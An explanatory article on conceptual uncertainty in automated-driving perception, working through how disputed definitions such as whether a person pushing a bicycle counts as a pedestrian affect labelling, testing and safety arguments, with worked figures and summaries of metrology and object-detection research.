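# Conceptual uncertainty: defining what a perception system must recognise before data is collected

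## What conceptual uncertainty is and where it enters a perception system

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about what is around it. In an automated car, it receives camera images and radar returns and produces statements such as "pedestrian, twenty metres ahead, walking", which the rest of the software uses to work out a speed and a path. Before anyone can build a perception system, someone has to decide which kinds of thing it must recognise. Each kind, with the attributes that matter to the task, is a concept, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or obstacle. People can agree on a word but disagree about what it covers. Conceptual uncertainty is the uncertainty that arises because different people can interpret a concept's definition differently.

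Two engineers can both clearly see a person pushing a bicycle along the edge of a road in daylight and still disagree about what to call that person. One counts a pedestrian, since the person is on foot and moves at walking pace, while the other counts a cyclist, since the person has a bicycle and may get on it at any moment. Such cases occur on real roads. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats pedestrian detection as a classic example of this difficulty, because algorithms do it well in some conditions, yet an unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" "remains an open issue".

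### Building a learned perception system

Nobody has managed to write rules over pixels that describe what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers therefore use supervised learning, in which they show a program many examples with the correct answers and adjust it until its answers are close to the correct ones.

The work starts with choosing the concepts and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the system is intended to operate. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example ODD of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction and parking lanes alongside, with pedestrians and stationary vehicles of various types. Developers work out which class labels their data must have from what a car must deal with in the ODD. They then record scenes and select some of them. Labellers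 outline each object in the recorded sensor data and choose a name for it, following a written labelling guideline. Part of the labelled data is used for training, in which a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that its output moves towards the labels. The developers keep another part for testing and count how often the model's output matches the labels. In operation, the model receives new sensor data without labels.

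So the model is trained only on examples that people have labelled using the definition of a pedestrian, or what they took it to be. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, accordingly treat the selected data sets as an implicit specification of the system, alongside the explicit one in the requirements documents. Test results also depend on how people applied the definition, because the test measures agreement with labels.

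Conceptual uncertainty also affects systems that don't use machine learning. Nolte and colleagues argue that any system for open roads needs a careful account of what it will encounter, however its makers implement it, and even a hand-written detector would need a definition of "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the difficulty of writing such a definition in formal logic. The definition refers to a leg, a torso, an arm and a head, and each of these is as hard to specify as the pedestrian. Machine learning moves the decision about what counts as a pedestrian from program code, which a reviewer could read, into a very large number of separate labels.

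### The perception triangle

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes perception using a "perception triangle", whose corners are real-world situations, sensor data and the concept. The side from the concept to the world represents the concept's meaning, which determines which things in real situations are instances of it. Perception goes from the world to the concept in two steps. Sensors first produce data from the light and radar reflections that reach them from the scene. An algorithm then interprets the data and fills in a conceptual representation, such as "pedestrian, standing still".

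The triangle can describe a single scene or the whole domain. In a single scene, the true state might be a pedestrian standing still, while the algorithm assigns some probability to "standing" and some to "walking slowly". Czarnecki and Salay call this limited knowledge of the true state perceptual uncertainty, and they suggest modelling it as a probability distribution over the possible states. They borrow the approach from measurement practice, where engineers estimate a spread because the true value is generally unknowable. But the distribution needs a list of possible states, and that list comes from the concept, which is defined for the whole domain. If the concept is unsettled, it is unclear which states the probabilities refer to.

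Czarnecki and Salay give the example of defining a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is reasonable, but a person pushing a bicycle is a boundary case, one on which reasonable interpretations differ. The person is not an occupant, but may or may not be a rider, because the definition does not specify whether "rider" means someone currently mounted or someone travelling with a bicycle. The pedestrian's attributes add a second problem. They include extent, so two labellers who both choose "pedestrian" may still draw different outlines, one around the person alone and the other around both the person and the bicycle.

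The triangle descends from the semiotic triangle of symbol, concept and thing referred to, which comes from the theory of signs. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022) at the German Aerospace Center use the semiotic triangle to state the problem exactly in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*. They model a person's understanding as a function C that assigns to every symbol s a set C(s) of things. Two people with functions C₁ and C₂ are congruent if C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every symbol they share. A reading of "pedestrian", meaning one complete interpretation that decides every case, is one such set, and the two engineers' sets differ by at least the person pushing the bicycle. In the paper's own example, "vehicle", an engineer may train on data that contain only some kinds of vehicle while the lawyer who interpreted the traffic rules had a wider class in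 mind, and the finished car then behaves wrongly near rail vehicles.

That example came out of practical work. The group turned 111 rules of the German road traffic act into formal statements, for which they needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these could not be completely formalised. For about half of all the terms, including "vehicle", the group relied on an explanation in ordinary language and assumed that a perception system could observe them. They acknowledge that this assumption still needs a justification, so I would not read the small number as a sign that the concepts behind the rules are mostly clear.

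### Seven factors, and the path of the first

Czarnecki and Salay then ask what makes perceptual uncertainty larger or smaller in a system built by supervised learning. They name seven factors.

| Factor | What is in doubt | Ways to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | What the concept covers, where its definition allows different interpretations | Expert review; statistics on labelling disagreement; feedback from labellers |
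| F2 Development situation and scenario coverage | Whether the training and test scenes cover the concept and the ODD | Coverage and frequency counts; field data, to find cases nobody thought of |
| F3 Situation or scenario uncertainty | The state of an object that the scene hides or blurs | Distance, occlusion, illumination, clutter |
| F4 Sensor properties | What the sensors lose through limited range or resolution, noise, or poor calibration | Sensitivity studies |
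| F5 Labelling uncertainty | Whether the labels are right | Established methods for measuring and reducing it |
| F6 Model uncertainty | What the model has learned and how it will decide | Confidence measures at run time |
| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | Whether training reflected the scenes and sensors met in operation | Detection of novel inputs |

Conceptual uncertainty comes first in the list because it acts through the others. It affects the choice of scenes (F2). A team collecting scenes for the pedestrian class has to decide whether to look for people pushing bicycles, for instance near railway stations. If the team considers them cyclists, it will not look for them and the pedestrian data will contain few of them, which affects what the model learns (F6). Conceptual uncertainty also affects the labels (F5), which are used in both training and testing, because two labellers who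 interpret a class differently will label the same kind of object differently.

The two paths can hide each other. If the guideline tells every labeller to write "cyclist" for anyone with a bicycle, the labels agree, the model learns them, and the test confirms that it has. But the intended concept, the reading that fits what the system is for, may group a person walking a bicycle with everyone else on foot, because the planning software expects a cyclist to travel at cycling speed. Agreement between labellers therefore doesn't show that they applied the intended concept. Burton and Herd call the wider problem the semantic gap, the distance between what people want from a system and what its specification states. They class the result as an insufficiency of specification rather than of performance.

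Czarnecki and Salay arrived at these links by reasoning and did not measure them. In their short position paper, they list systematic measurement of the factors and their effects as a next step. They also describe missing scenes as reducing perceptual uncertainty, though their argument plainly needs the opposite. It seems hard to deny that the concept influences the labels, but the size of that influence in any particular system has to be measured.

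### The same person, with other things wrong

If the person with the bicycle is in fog, a labeller may be unable to tell from the recording whether there is a bicycle, or whether the person is sitting on it. This is situation uncertainty (F3). The concept may be entirely clear, but the scene hides the object, and a recording from closer up would resolve the doubt. Fog can impair detection even when the concept is clear. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which fog degraded pedestrian detection. Under degraded visibility, the detector's confidence fell substantially. It consistently missed children, although they are clearly pedestrians, and sometimes detected adults late.

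A labeller can also make a slip, such as clicking on "car" by accident when the view is clear and they regard the person as a pedestrian. A labeller who slipped will change the label when shown the picture again, whereas one who believes the person is a cyclist will repeat it. Slips still do damage, and Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that unconscious bias can concentrate the errors in particular classes.

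Czarnecki and Salay's labelling factor covers all of these, since labellers may disagree over the concept, lack information because of the scene or the sensors, or make a mistake. A count of disagreements alone therefore does not measure conceptual uncertainty. The same mixture appears in research on how people interpret text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports earlier work that separates one person's doubt about an item, often caused by too little context, from divergence between people who see it differently. It also reports that for many examples the disagreement persisted when researchers collected more judgements and supplied more context. That finding comes from language tasks and does not transfer directly to pictures, but the distinction does. A labeller squinting at fog is in doubt, while the two engineers in daylight disagree even though neither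 has any doubt.

Now suppose everybody agrees that the person is a pedestrian, but the training data contain no one pushing a bicycle. The model will still produce an answer, and nobody can say in advance which. This is model uncertainty (F6), caused here by a gap in coverage (F2), and the obvious remedy is to add correctly labelled examples. Uncertainty about the operating conditions (F7) is related, but concerns whether the conditions in operation resemble those in development. For example, the training data may have included plenty of people with bicycles, all in one city by day, while the car now drives at night among people pushing loaded cargo bicycles, or one of its cameras has slipped out of alignment.

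The practical way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would resolve each one. A better view resolves the foggy scene, a second look corrects the slip, and suitable examples help with the gap in training. None of these helps with the person in daylight, and neither does collecting more scenes under the same guideline, because somebody has to decide what the word should cover.

### Aleatory, epistemic, ontological

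Engineers usually divide uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses wheel diameters, which a car needs to measure its speed, as an example of the epistemic kind. Uncertainty about them is large just after the start, and measurements reduce it.

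Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is the possibility that a model leaves out something relevant altogether (an "unknown unknown"). They illustrate all three kinds with a universe of two planets. An observer who models only the probability of finding a planet in a given region faces aleatory uncertainty about where it is now. The observer has estimated those probabilities from a limited number of sightings, and the error in the estimates is epistemic uncertainty. The ontological uncertainty becomes apparent when the planets move in a way the observer's model can't explain, because it omits a third planet. More observation of the same sort reduces epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty calls for a new analysis of the domain and an extension of the model.

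They apply the scheme to a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. In the example, 60% of the objects encountered are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. The split expresses aleatory uncertainty, and the unknown category represents ontological uncertainty. But the 30% depends on what counts as a pedestrian. If one object in a hundred is a person pushing a bicycle, and the 30% includes them, a colleague who excludes them would record 29% pedestrians and 11% unknown on the same street.

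Conceptual uncertainty fits only partly into the ontological and epistemic kinds. The ontological kind fits when the people who wrote the definition never thought of the case. Gansch and Adee admit that its boundary with the epistemic kind is blurred, and offer surprise at new behaviour as a subjective test. The person with the bicycle does not qualify as ontological by that test, since everyone has seen one. The epistemic kind fits a little better, because one could learn the designers' purpose by asking them. It fits badly if they never had a view on the matter, because they would then have to decide the answer when asked.

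The usual calculations may even file the dispute under chance. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, sets out a common method. Engineers obtain several predictions for the same image from variants of a network, each a probability p. They then compute entropies H, which for two possible answers run from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split):

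- total uncertainty = H(E(p)), the entropy of the average prediction
- aleatoric part = E(H(p)), the average of the separate entropies
- epistemic part = the difference between them

Suppose half the labels for people pushing bicycles are "pedestrian" and half are "cyclist", and nothing in the images predicts which. In the ideal case, every variant learns to predict 0.5, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If the training data instead contained nobody pushing a bicycle, and half the variants predicted 1 and half predicted 0, the total would again be 1 bit, but all of it epistemic. The method separates the two situations correctly as far as the data go, but it classes the labelling disagreement as irreducible noise, even though people could resolve it by agreeing on a definition. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to "inherent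 ambiguities in the data, like measurement noise", and a formula that uses only the data cannot distinguish an ambiguous labelling guideline from a noisy camera.

Authors differ over the labels. Westhofen and colleagues call uncertain information from a rain sensor epistemic, whereas others would call sensor noise aleatoric. Westhofen and colleagues also separate vagueness from all three of Gansch and Adee's kinds. They call a concept vague if there is something whose membership nobody can determine exactly, even with all the necessary information. This is close to the case of the person with the bicycle, but not identical, because two people's concepts can each be perfectly sharp and still conflict. "Ontological" has an even looser meaning. Burton and Herd use it where a phenomenon exists on a different level from its parts, as "pedestrian" does relative to a set of pixel values. Fauriat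 (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a preprint whose author discloses that a language model generated its prose, applies the word to any doubt about whether one's variables and categories are adequate. Conceptual uncertainty would often fall under that broad sense, but the two differ because a whole team can agree on an inadequate category.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that telling aleatory from epistemic uncertainty can be hard and is not crucial, since engineers can quantify both and combine them in one estimate of risk. That seems right for wheel diameters. A dispute about what a word means is different, because engineers need a definite event to assign a probability to, and "the system fails to recognise a pedestrian" is not definite until they agree on what counts as a pedestrian. If the car reports "cyclist" for the person pushing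 the bicycle, the two engineers will disagree about whether it made an error.

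## Why more training data does not remove it

Recording more streets would not settle the two engineers' disagreement. They would have more pictures of people pushing bicycles, and they would disagree about each new one for the same reason as before. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a name and an explanation for the part of an uncertainty that persists in this way.

### Measuring a quantity nobody has fully defined

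Metrologists call the quantity someone intends to measure the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains the field's common vocabulary. It defines definitional uncertainty as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that arises because any description of the measurand has limited detail. A note to the entry describes this as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

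JCGM's (2008) guide to measurement uncertainty, known to engineers as the GUM, gives an example in which the measurand is the thickness of a sheet of material at a specified temperature. A technician measures the sheet at one place with a micrometer and corrects the reading for temperature, jaw pressure and the instrument's calibration, which gives a good estimate of the thickness at that place. The technician would have found a different thickness elsewhere on the sheet, and it would have satisfied the definition of the measurand equally well, because the definition doesn't specify a place.

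Suppose the sheet is 2.00 mm thick at one corner and 2.03 mm in the middle. A thousand readings at the corner would bring the average closer to 2.00 mm, and a better micrometer would add decimal places, but neither would reduce the 0.03 mm difference. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. With the sheet, some of that doubt is about which true value the definition refers to, and even a perfect instrument would measure only one of the candidates. This sets a lower limit on the uncertainty that can be reduced only by completing the definition, for instance by specifying the thickness at the centre or the mean of nine marked points.

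The same guide has a formula that shows which uncertainties repetition can reduce. A technician takes n readings, averages them to q̄, and corrects the average with a scale factor β and an offset α. The squared uncertainty of the result is

u² = u²(α) + q̄² · u²(β) + β² · s²/n

where s² is the variance of single readings. Only the last term contains n. Ten times as many readings make it ten times smaller, while the doubt about the offset and the scale factor stays where it was. An incomplete definition behaves like those first two terms, since the number of readings has no effect on it.

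Whether the floor matters depends on the accuracy someone needs. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) uses the example of a bore's diameter. "Diameter" may be an adequate definition for rough work but not for precise work, because a real hole is never perfectly round and so has more than one diameter. JCGM advises defining a measurand in enough detail to make this uncertainty negligible compared with the required accuracy, but acknowledges that this is not always practicable. The same applies to "pedestrian". A shop that counts passers-by can probably ignore people with bicycles, but a car may not be able to, because it has to predict where they will be in two seconds.

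### From a thickness to a class

The GUM requires engineers to identify and assess every source of uncertainty when they measure a physical quantity. Czarnecki and Salay propose extending this requirement to all perception tasks. Under their proposal, a classifier's accuracy on a test set is one observable quantity among several, and engineers also have to consider how good and how representative the test set is.

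Extending definitional uncertainty to class labels is an analogy, because a class label is not a quantity. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's output is a nominal property, one without magnitude, such as a blood group. The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* explicitly excludes nominal properties from measurement and uses the term "examination" instead. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition, which went to ballot in April 2026, keeps definitional uncertainty for measurements and adds a chapter on nominal properties. That chapter has an entry for "examination uncertainty" but none for the part that comes from an incomplete definition.

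The technician can report a thickness of 2.015 mm, give or take 0.015 mm, and cover both candidates, but nothing lies halfway between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Bilson and colleagues note that nominal properties have no natural notion of distance, and that their only average is the most frequent value. Since a class can't have a margin around a value, its definitional uncertainty can instead be expressed as a disputed share, the proportion of encountered objects whose label depends on which of two readings is used.

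It is also easy to leave doubt about what the classes mean out of an account of uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues list five contributions to the uncertainty of a classifier's prediction: errors in the training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, the estimates of its parameters, and errors in new inputs. The second is the closest to doubt about what the classes mean. They call it inherent in the task but add that it depends on the choice of input variables. Another sensor might therefore reduce it, but no sensor would reduce the doubt about the person in daylight.

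Analysts have long separated cloud from clear sky in satellite images by comparing the reflected light with a threshold. When a laboratory tests water for mercury, the limit is already set, but experts often have to choose the threshold for cloud. Bilson and colleagues count that choice as an additional source of uncertainty that standard conformity testing does not consider. The choice presumably involves deciding how thin a haze still counts as cloud.

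### Two readings, one classifier

For classifiers, a short argument puts a number on the floor. Take two readings, A and B, that are both compatible with the same labelled data. Under A, a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and under B the person is a cyclist. Let D be the set of objects on which A and B differ, and d the disputed share, so that an encountered object falls in D with probability d. For a classifier h, let error_A(h) be the proportion of encountered objects on which h gives a different answer from A, and error_B(h) the proportion on which it gives a different answer from B. Then, for any h whatever,

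error_A(h) + error_B(h) ≥ d

The proof takes two lines:

1. On every object in D, A and B give different answers, so the single answer from h differs from at least one of them.
2. Objects in D make up a share d of all encountered objects, so the two error rates add up to at least d.

If two numbers add up to at least d, the larger is at least d/2. The argument does not depend on the number of training examples, so the result holds at any sample size.

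The inequality would hold even for a reading that the labels had ruled out. Compatibility matters because it prevents training from helping. If the labels would have been the same whichever reading the company intended, training produces the same h either way, and that h must be accurate under both readings. This can happen because the labelled examples include nobody pushing a bicycle. It can also happen when they include many such people, but the labellers labelled them by habit, without knowing what the company wanted.

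The argument assumes that the classifier gives one answer per object, that each reading decides every case, and that every wrong answer counts the same. It also assumes that both error rates refer to the same population of objects. This should be the population the system encounters in operation, where the share of disputed objects may differ from that in the training data. If h may answer "undecided" and this is not counted as an error, the bound no longer applies to the objects that receive that answer, but another part of the car must then operate without a classification for them.

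An error of d/2 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a classifier can reach it only by following A on half of the disputed objects and B on the rest. The planning software would then receive "pedestrian" for one person with a bicycle and "cyclist" for the next, which fits neither engineer's idea of the class. A classifier that follows A consistently labels every disputed object correctly under A and incorrectly under B, so its error is 0 under A and d under B.

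### What a test can report

Suppose, with invented figures, that the definitions disagree on 3% of objects (d = 3%) and that 70% of labellers follow definition A. The company sends each object to one labeller chosen at random, nothing in the picture indicates who labelled it, and labellers make no other mistakes. The usual training objective scores a model by the probability it gives to the observed labels. With unlimited data, the model scores best on disputed objects by giving A's answer a probability of 0.7. The software then applies a threshold of 0.5 and reports A's answer for every disputed object.

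The developers test this model on held-out objects with labels from the same pool. On the disputed objects, 30% of the labels follow B and differ from the model's output, so the test error is 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9%. The true error, measured against the intended concept, is 0% if the company intended A and 3% if it intended B. The expected true error would be 0.9% if the probability that the company intended A were 70%, the same as the share of labels that follow A, but there is no reason for the two to match.

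A larger test set makes the 0.9% figure more precise. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and its long-run value, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and n test objects. With 10,000 objects it is 0.094 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.71% to 1.09%. With 1,000,000 objects it is 0.0094 points, and the interval shrinks to 0.88% to 0.92%. Neither interval contains 0% or 3%, the only two values the true error can have, so the developers have paid for a hundred times as many labels without answering either engineer's question.

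Then the company changes supplier, and 40% of the new labellers follow A while 60% follow B. If the developers test the old model on the new labels, its error doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%, although neither the model nor the streets have changed. If they train a fresh model on the new labels alone, it outputs 0.4 for A's answer and follows B. If they mix the two sets, the result depends on the proportions. With equal numbers of disputed objects from each supplier, the model outputs 0.55 and still follows A. Once added data brings the new supplier's share of these objects above two thirds, the output drops below 0.5 and the car changes how it treats every person pushing a bicycle, although nobody decided that it should.

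| Labels used | Reading the model follows | Test error | True error if A intended | True error if B intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test 70% A | A | 0.9% | 0% | 3% |
| Training 70% A, test 40% A | A | 1.8% | 0% | 3% |
| Training and test 40% A | B | 1.2% | 3% | 0% |
| Training and test 100% A | A | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The last row gives figures for the earlier case, where a guideline makes every labeller follow the same reading. If the system makes no errors on a million test objects, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of objects) puts the error rate below 0.0003% with 95% confidence. But if the guideline chose A and the planning software needed B, the car is still wrong about 3% of the objects it meets. The same would happen if a vision-language model labelled the data and applied A throughout.

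*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contains a theorem that makes the relation between agreement and accuracy exact. Suppose that one labeller's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Then the average accuracy of K labellers, judged against a true label nobody has seen, is at most

√( (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(labellers i and j agree) )

In the 70/30 pool, two different labellers disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the disputed objects, or 1.26% of all objects. For a large pool, the theorem then limits average accuracy to √0.9874, about 99.4%, so some labels must be wrong. The actual average is 99.1% if the company intended A and 97.9% if it intended B, both within the limit. When all labellers agree, the limit is 100%, so their agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

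### Ceilings in real data sets

The worked example assumes how much labellers disagree. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) tried to measure how far contradictory labels limit the scores of object detectors on real data. They needed images that at least two people had labelled independently, which are rare. Their main source was 5,000 images from LVIS, a collection of everyday scenes with 1,203 classes. Two people had labelled each of these images under the same guideline.

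The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). It counts a box as correct if the class matches and the box overlaps sufficiently with a labelled one, and it averages over classes and over a range of overlap requirements. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used mAP to compare human labellers, treating one person's boxes as the truth and the other's as a detector's output. They swapped the roles at random and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random samples of 500 images. The mean was 65.08 out of 100 (95% interval 62.64 to 67.52). The best detector they tested scored 66.8 on the same images. On this benchmark, the detector's boxes matched the labels about as well as one labeller's boxes matched another's.

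They extended the method to two data sets in which some or all images had more than two labellers. For these they calculated an agreement statistic and converted it to mAP using a straight line fitted to the data sets with two labellers per image. The line fitted well (R² = 0.85), though they caution that the converted figures may be less reliable. For TexBiG, a set of document pages, the interval was 80.28 to 83.50, while the best published model scored 49.84. For VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with three readers each, the interval was 44.12 to 50.05, and the best published model scored 31.4. Something other than contradictory labels was limiting the models on both sets. The paper's general conclusion that models now have enough capacity for current object detection problems is based on LVIS alone.

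These ceilings also reflect causes other than conceptual uncertainty. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst sort the contradictions into types, and the most common were different class names and objects that one labeller had missed. A missed object is usually a slip. Their example picture of a kitchen shows several causes together. Only one labeller's box for a cupboard includes the drawer, two cupboards boxed separately by one labeller share a single box in the other's version, and one labeller marks a window as a cupboard. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst attribute the window error to poor image quality and the merged cupboards to the guideline. The disagreement over the drawer could come from the guideline or the labeller. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the LVIS figure a better definition would remove.

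Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also had two sets, drawn from COCO and Open Images, in which a second group had relabelled existing pictures. Agreement was far lower in these sets, with means of 28.39 and 20.55. They resemble the change of supplier in the example, since the two groups worked under different guidelines. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst excluded them from their ceilings for that reason, and because the selection of pictures was biased, some files seemed to be incomplete, and suspiciously many boxes matched perfectly. The low figures therefore don't measure how much a change of guidelines reduces agreement.

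"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for any of these numbers. In the 70/30 example, two labellers contradict each other on 1.26% of objects, but the model contradicts a labeller on only 0.9%, because it always sides with the majority. It may still be wrong on every disputed object. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst warn that a model can exceed the limit if one labelling convention dominates. As a safeguard, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which deals with labels for emotions, splits each item's labellers into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the classifier on the other. If a classifier still beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the rule is to suspect a leak of test labels, a mismatch in procedure or a ceiling set too low, and never to conclude that the model is superhuman. The limit also holds only for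 the same kind of input and the same population of labellers. In the example, the lowest test error any model can reach is 0.9% with the first supplier and 1.2% with the second.

### Majority votes

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst summarise Barbara Plank's scheme of four strategies for training on contradictory labels. A team can combine the labels for each item into one, filter out the labels it considers noise, learn from the separate labels directly, or use the separate labels together with a single agreed set.

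The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which works very well against slips. If each of three labellers independently clicks on the wrong class 5% of the time, at least two of them will mislabel the same object only about 0.7% of the time. More labels per object reduce the rate further, so more data of the same kind is the right remedy for slips.

On disputed objects, the vote also converges, but on whatever most labellers think. With three labellers from the 70/30 pool, the majority follows A on 78% of the disputed objects, and with eleven it does so on 92%. A model that follows A has a measured error of 0.65% against the three-labeller votes and 0.23% against the eleven-labeller votes. The measured error falls as the developers pay for more votes, but if the company intended B, the true error stays at 3%. With the second supplier's labellers, the same procedure converges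 on B.

A majority vote is good evidence of the intended reading when labellers make their errors independently. If each labeller independently had a 70% chance of finding that reading, a majority of eleven would find it 92% of the time, and a larger panel would be almost certain to. But the labellers' errors are not independent, because they have all read the same guideline, have all heard people use the word "pedestrian" in conversation, and all lack the same knowledge of what the planning software does with the class. Adding more labellers without that knowledge doesn't supply it. If labellers did know the purpose, their votes would deserve much more weight.

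A company can define "pedestrian" as whatever most labellers say it is. That closes the gap, because the company has then made a decision. But it is a poor way to decide, since the vote produces a list of answers and no rule. Labellers could vote differently on the next object, such as a person pushing a loaded cargo bicycle.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of labellers who chose each class, rather than only the most common choice. If seven out of ten labellers write "pedestrian" and three write "cyclist", the training target is 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist. Soft labels can draw attention to the objects people disagree about and allow the car's other systems to respond more cautiously. They also let the model learn the right proportions from fewer pictures. With unlimited data they add nothing to training, because a model trained on single labels already outputs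 0.7 for pedestrian.

Bilson and colleagues describe reporting a classification as the most probable class and its probability. The person with the bicycle is reported as "pedestrian, 0.7", and so is a blurred figure who is a pedestrian in seven out of ten such pictures. Waiting for a closer view would help with the blurred figure, but the 0.7 for the person with the bicycle reflects how the company's labellers classify such cases and would change with the supplier. Planning software would be wrong to treat it as a 70% chance that the person will move like someone on foot.

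The bound also applies to models that output probabilities. Suppose we measure the error on each object as the probability the model gives to answers other than the intended one. On disputed objects, the model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 if the company intended A and 0.7 if it intended B. Averaged over all objects, these errors are 0.9% and 2.1%, which again add up to 3%. An output of 0.5 would make both errors 1.5%, which is d/2. Soft labels let a team spread the error between the readings, but someone still has to decide whether the car should brake when the output is 0.7.

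### Finding gaps in the data

More data does turn up cases nobody thought of, which is the best argument for collecting it, and quantity matters when those cases are rare. Suppose one in 100,000 encountered objects is a person standing on the back of a moving cargo bicycle. A sample of 10,000 objects has about a one in ten chance of containing such a person, and a sample of a million almost certainly contains several. If two labellers then label that person differently, the team has found a conceptual gap that it could hardly have found by thinking. Metrologists find incomplete definitions in a similar way. JCGM notes that inadequate specification can lead to discrepancies between laboratories that are supposedly measuring the same quantity.

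Someone still has to notice the conceptual uncertainty, and the labels may not show it. If only one person labels each object, no object can have conflicting labels. If all the labellers share an interpretation that doesn't suit the task, even ten labels per object will look consistent. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst recommend having several people label a portion of every data set, which addresses the first problem but not the second.

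Data on how people behave can help more. A team could track people pushing bicycles in its recordings and see how they move over the next few seconds. If nearly all of them continue at walking pace, that is a good reason to group them with pedestrians, provided the class is meant to predict movement. If it is meant to predict who might suddenly ride off, the few who mount may matter more. The team can measure how often each happens, but this helps it choose a grouping only after somebody has said what the class is for.

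Suppose the company chooses B. In a training set of a million objects, the team has to find the 30,000 disputed ones and correct the 21,000 labels that follow A. It has to correct the test set in the same way. The test then measures agreement with the intended concept, and any remaining error on people with bicycles is ordinary error, which more examples can reduce.

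## Deciding which distinctions the system must make

To choose between readings A and B, a company needs to know how the car will use the class. Either reading would do if the car would act the same way towards a pedestrian and a cyclist in every situation in its ODD. If it would slow down for only one of them, the choice matters, and the people who know how the planning software uses the class can help the company choose. The first task is therefore to derive the classes from the differences in how the car must act.

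Everyday words or an existing labelled dataset may not supply the distinctions a system needs. Datasets differ widely even in how many classes they have. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) lists 23 for *nuScenes*, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and 27 and 9 for two datasets recorded from trucks. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) found no clear connection between the categories in driving datasets and the requirements of safety or law.

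### From a hazard to a class

The derivation starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers look for situations where the car's actions, combined with other road users' reactions, lead to harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of a car waiting to turn left at an intersection. If it turns when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop, the two collide. The car therefore has to wait for a long enough gap, so it needs to know whether a vehicle is coming, where it is and how fast it is moving, but not whether it is a taxi.

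The same steps work for a person near the road:

1. **Hazard:** the car hits a person who enters its lane.
2. **Required behaviour:** the car drives slowly enough to stop before it reaches the person's path, unless it will have passed before the person gets there.
3. **Facts:** the car needs the person's distance from the lane, how soon they could reach it, whether they have priority, and how badly a collision would hurt them.
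4. **Candidate classes:** these are groups of road users for whom the facts in step 3 usually differ.

Sensors can measure the distance, but how soon the person could reach the lane depends on what they do next. The class gives the planning software a basis for estimating that.

Safety engineers have worked backwards in this way for some time, mostly to find out how accurate a detector has to be. Salay and colleagues summarise one example, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). It starts from the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives, among other things, that the detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. Salay and colleagues find the example compelling but say that it offers no general approach. Their own approach pairs each dangerous situation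 with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it, such as the detector missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

One definition of a perception error uses T(x) for the correct output on sensor data x and counts every other output as a misperception. This definition assumes that the concept to be recognised is already settled. Two readings of the concept give two functions, T_A and T_B, which differ on a person pushing a bicycle. Before settling on T, a team can list the dangerous situations and ask whether confusing two candidate classes could contribute to a crash in any of them. If it couldn't, the team has no safety reason to separate the two classes.

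*Safe AI* (2022) puts the backward step into a formula. If S is the set of safe states, the weakest precondition wp(controller)(S) is the least demanding condition on the controller's input that still keeps the system in S. Perception then has to satisfy

perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

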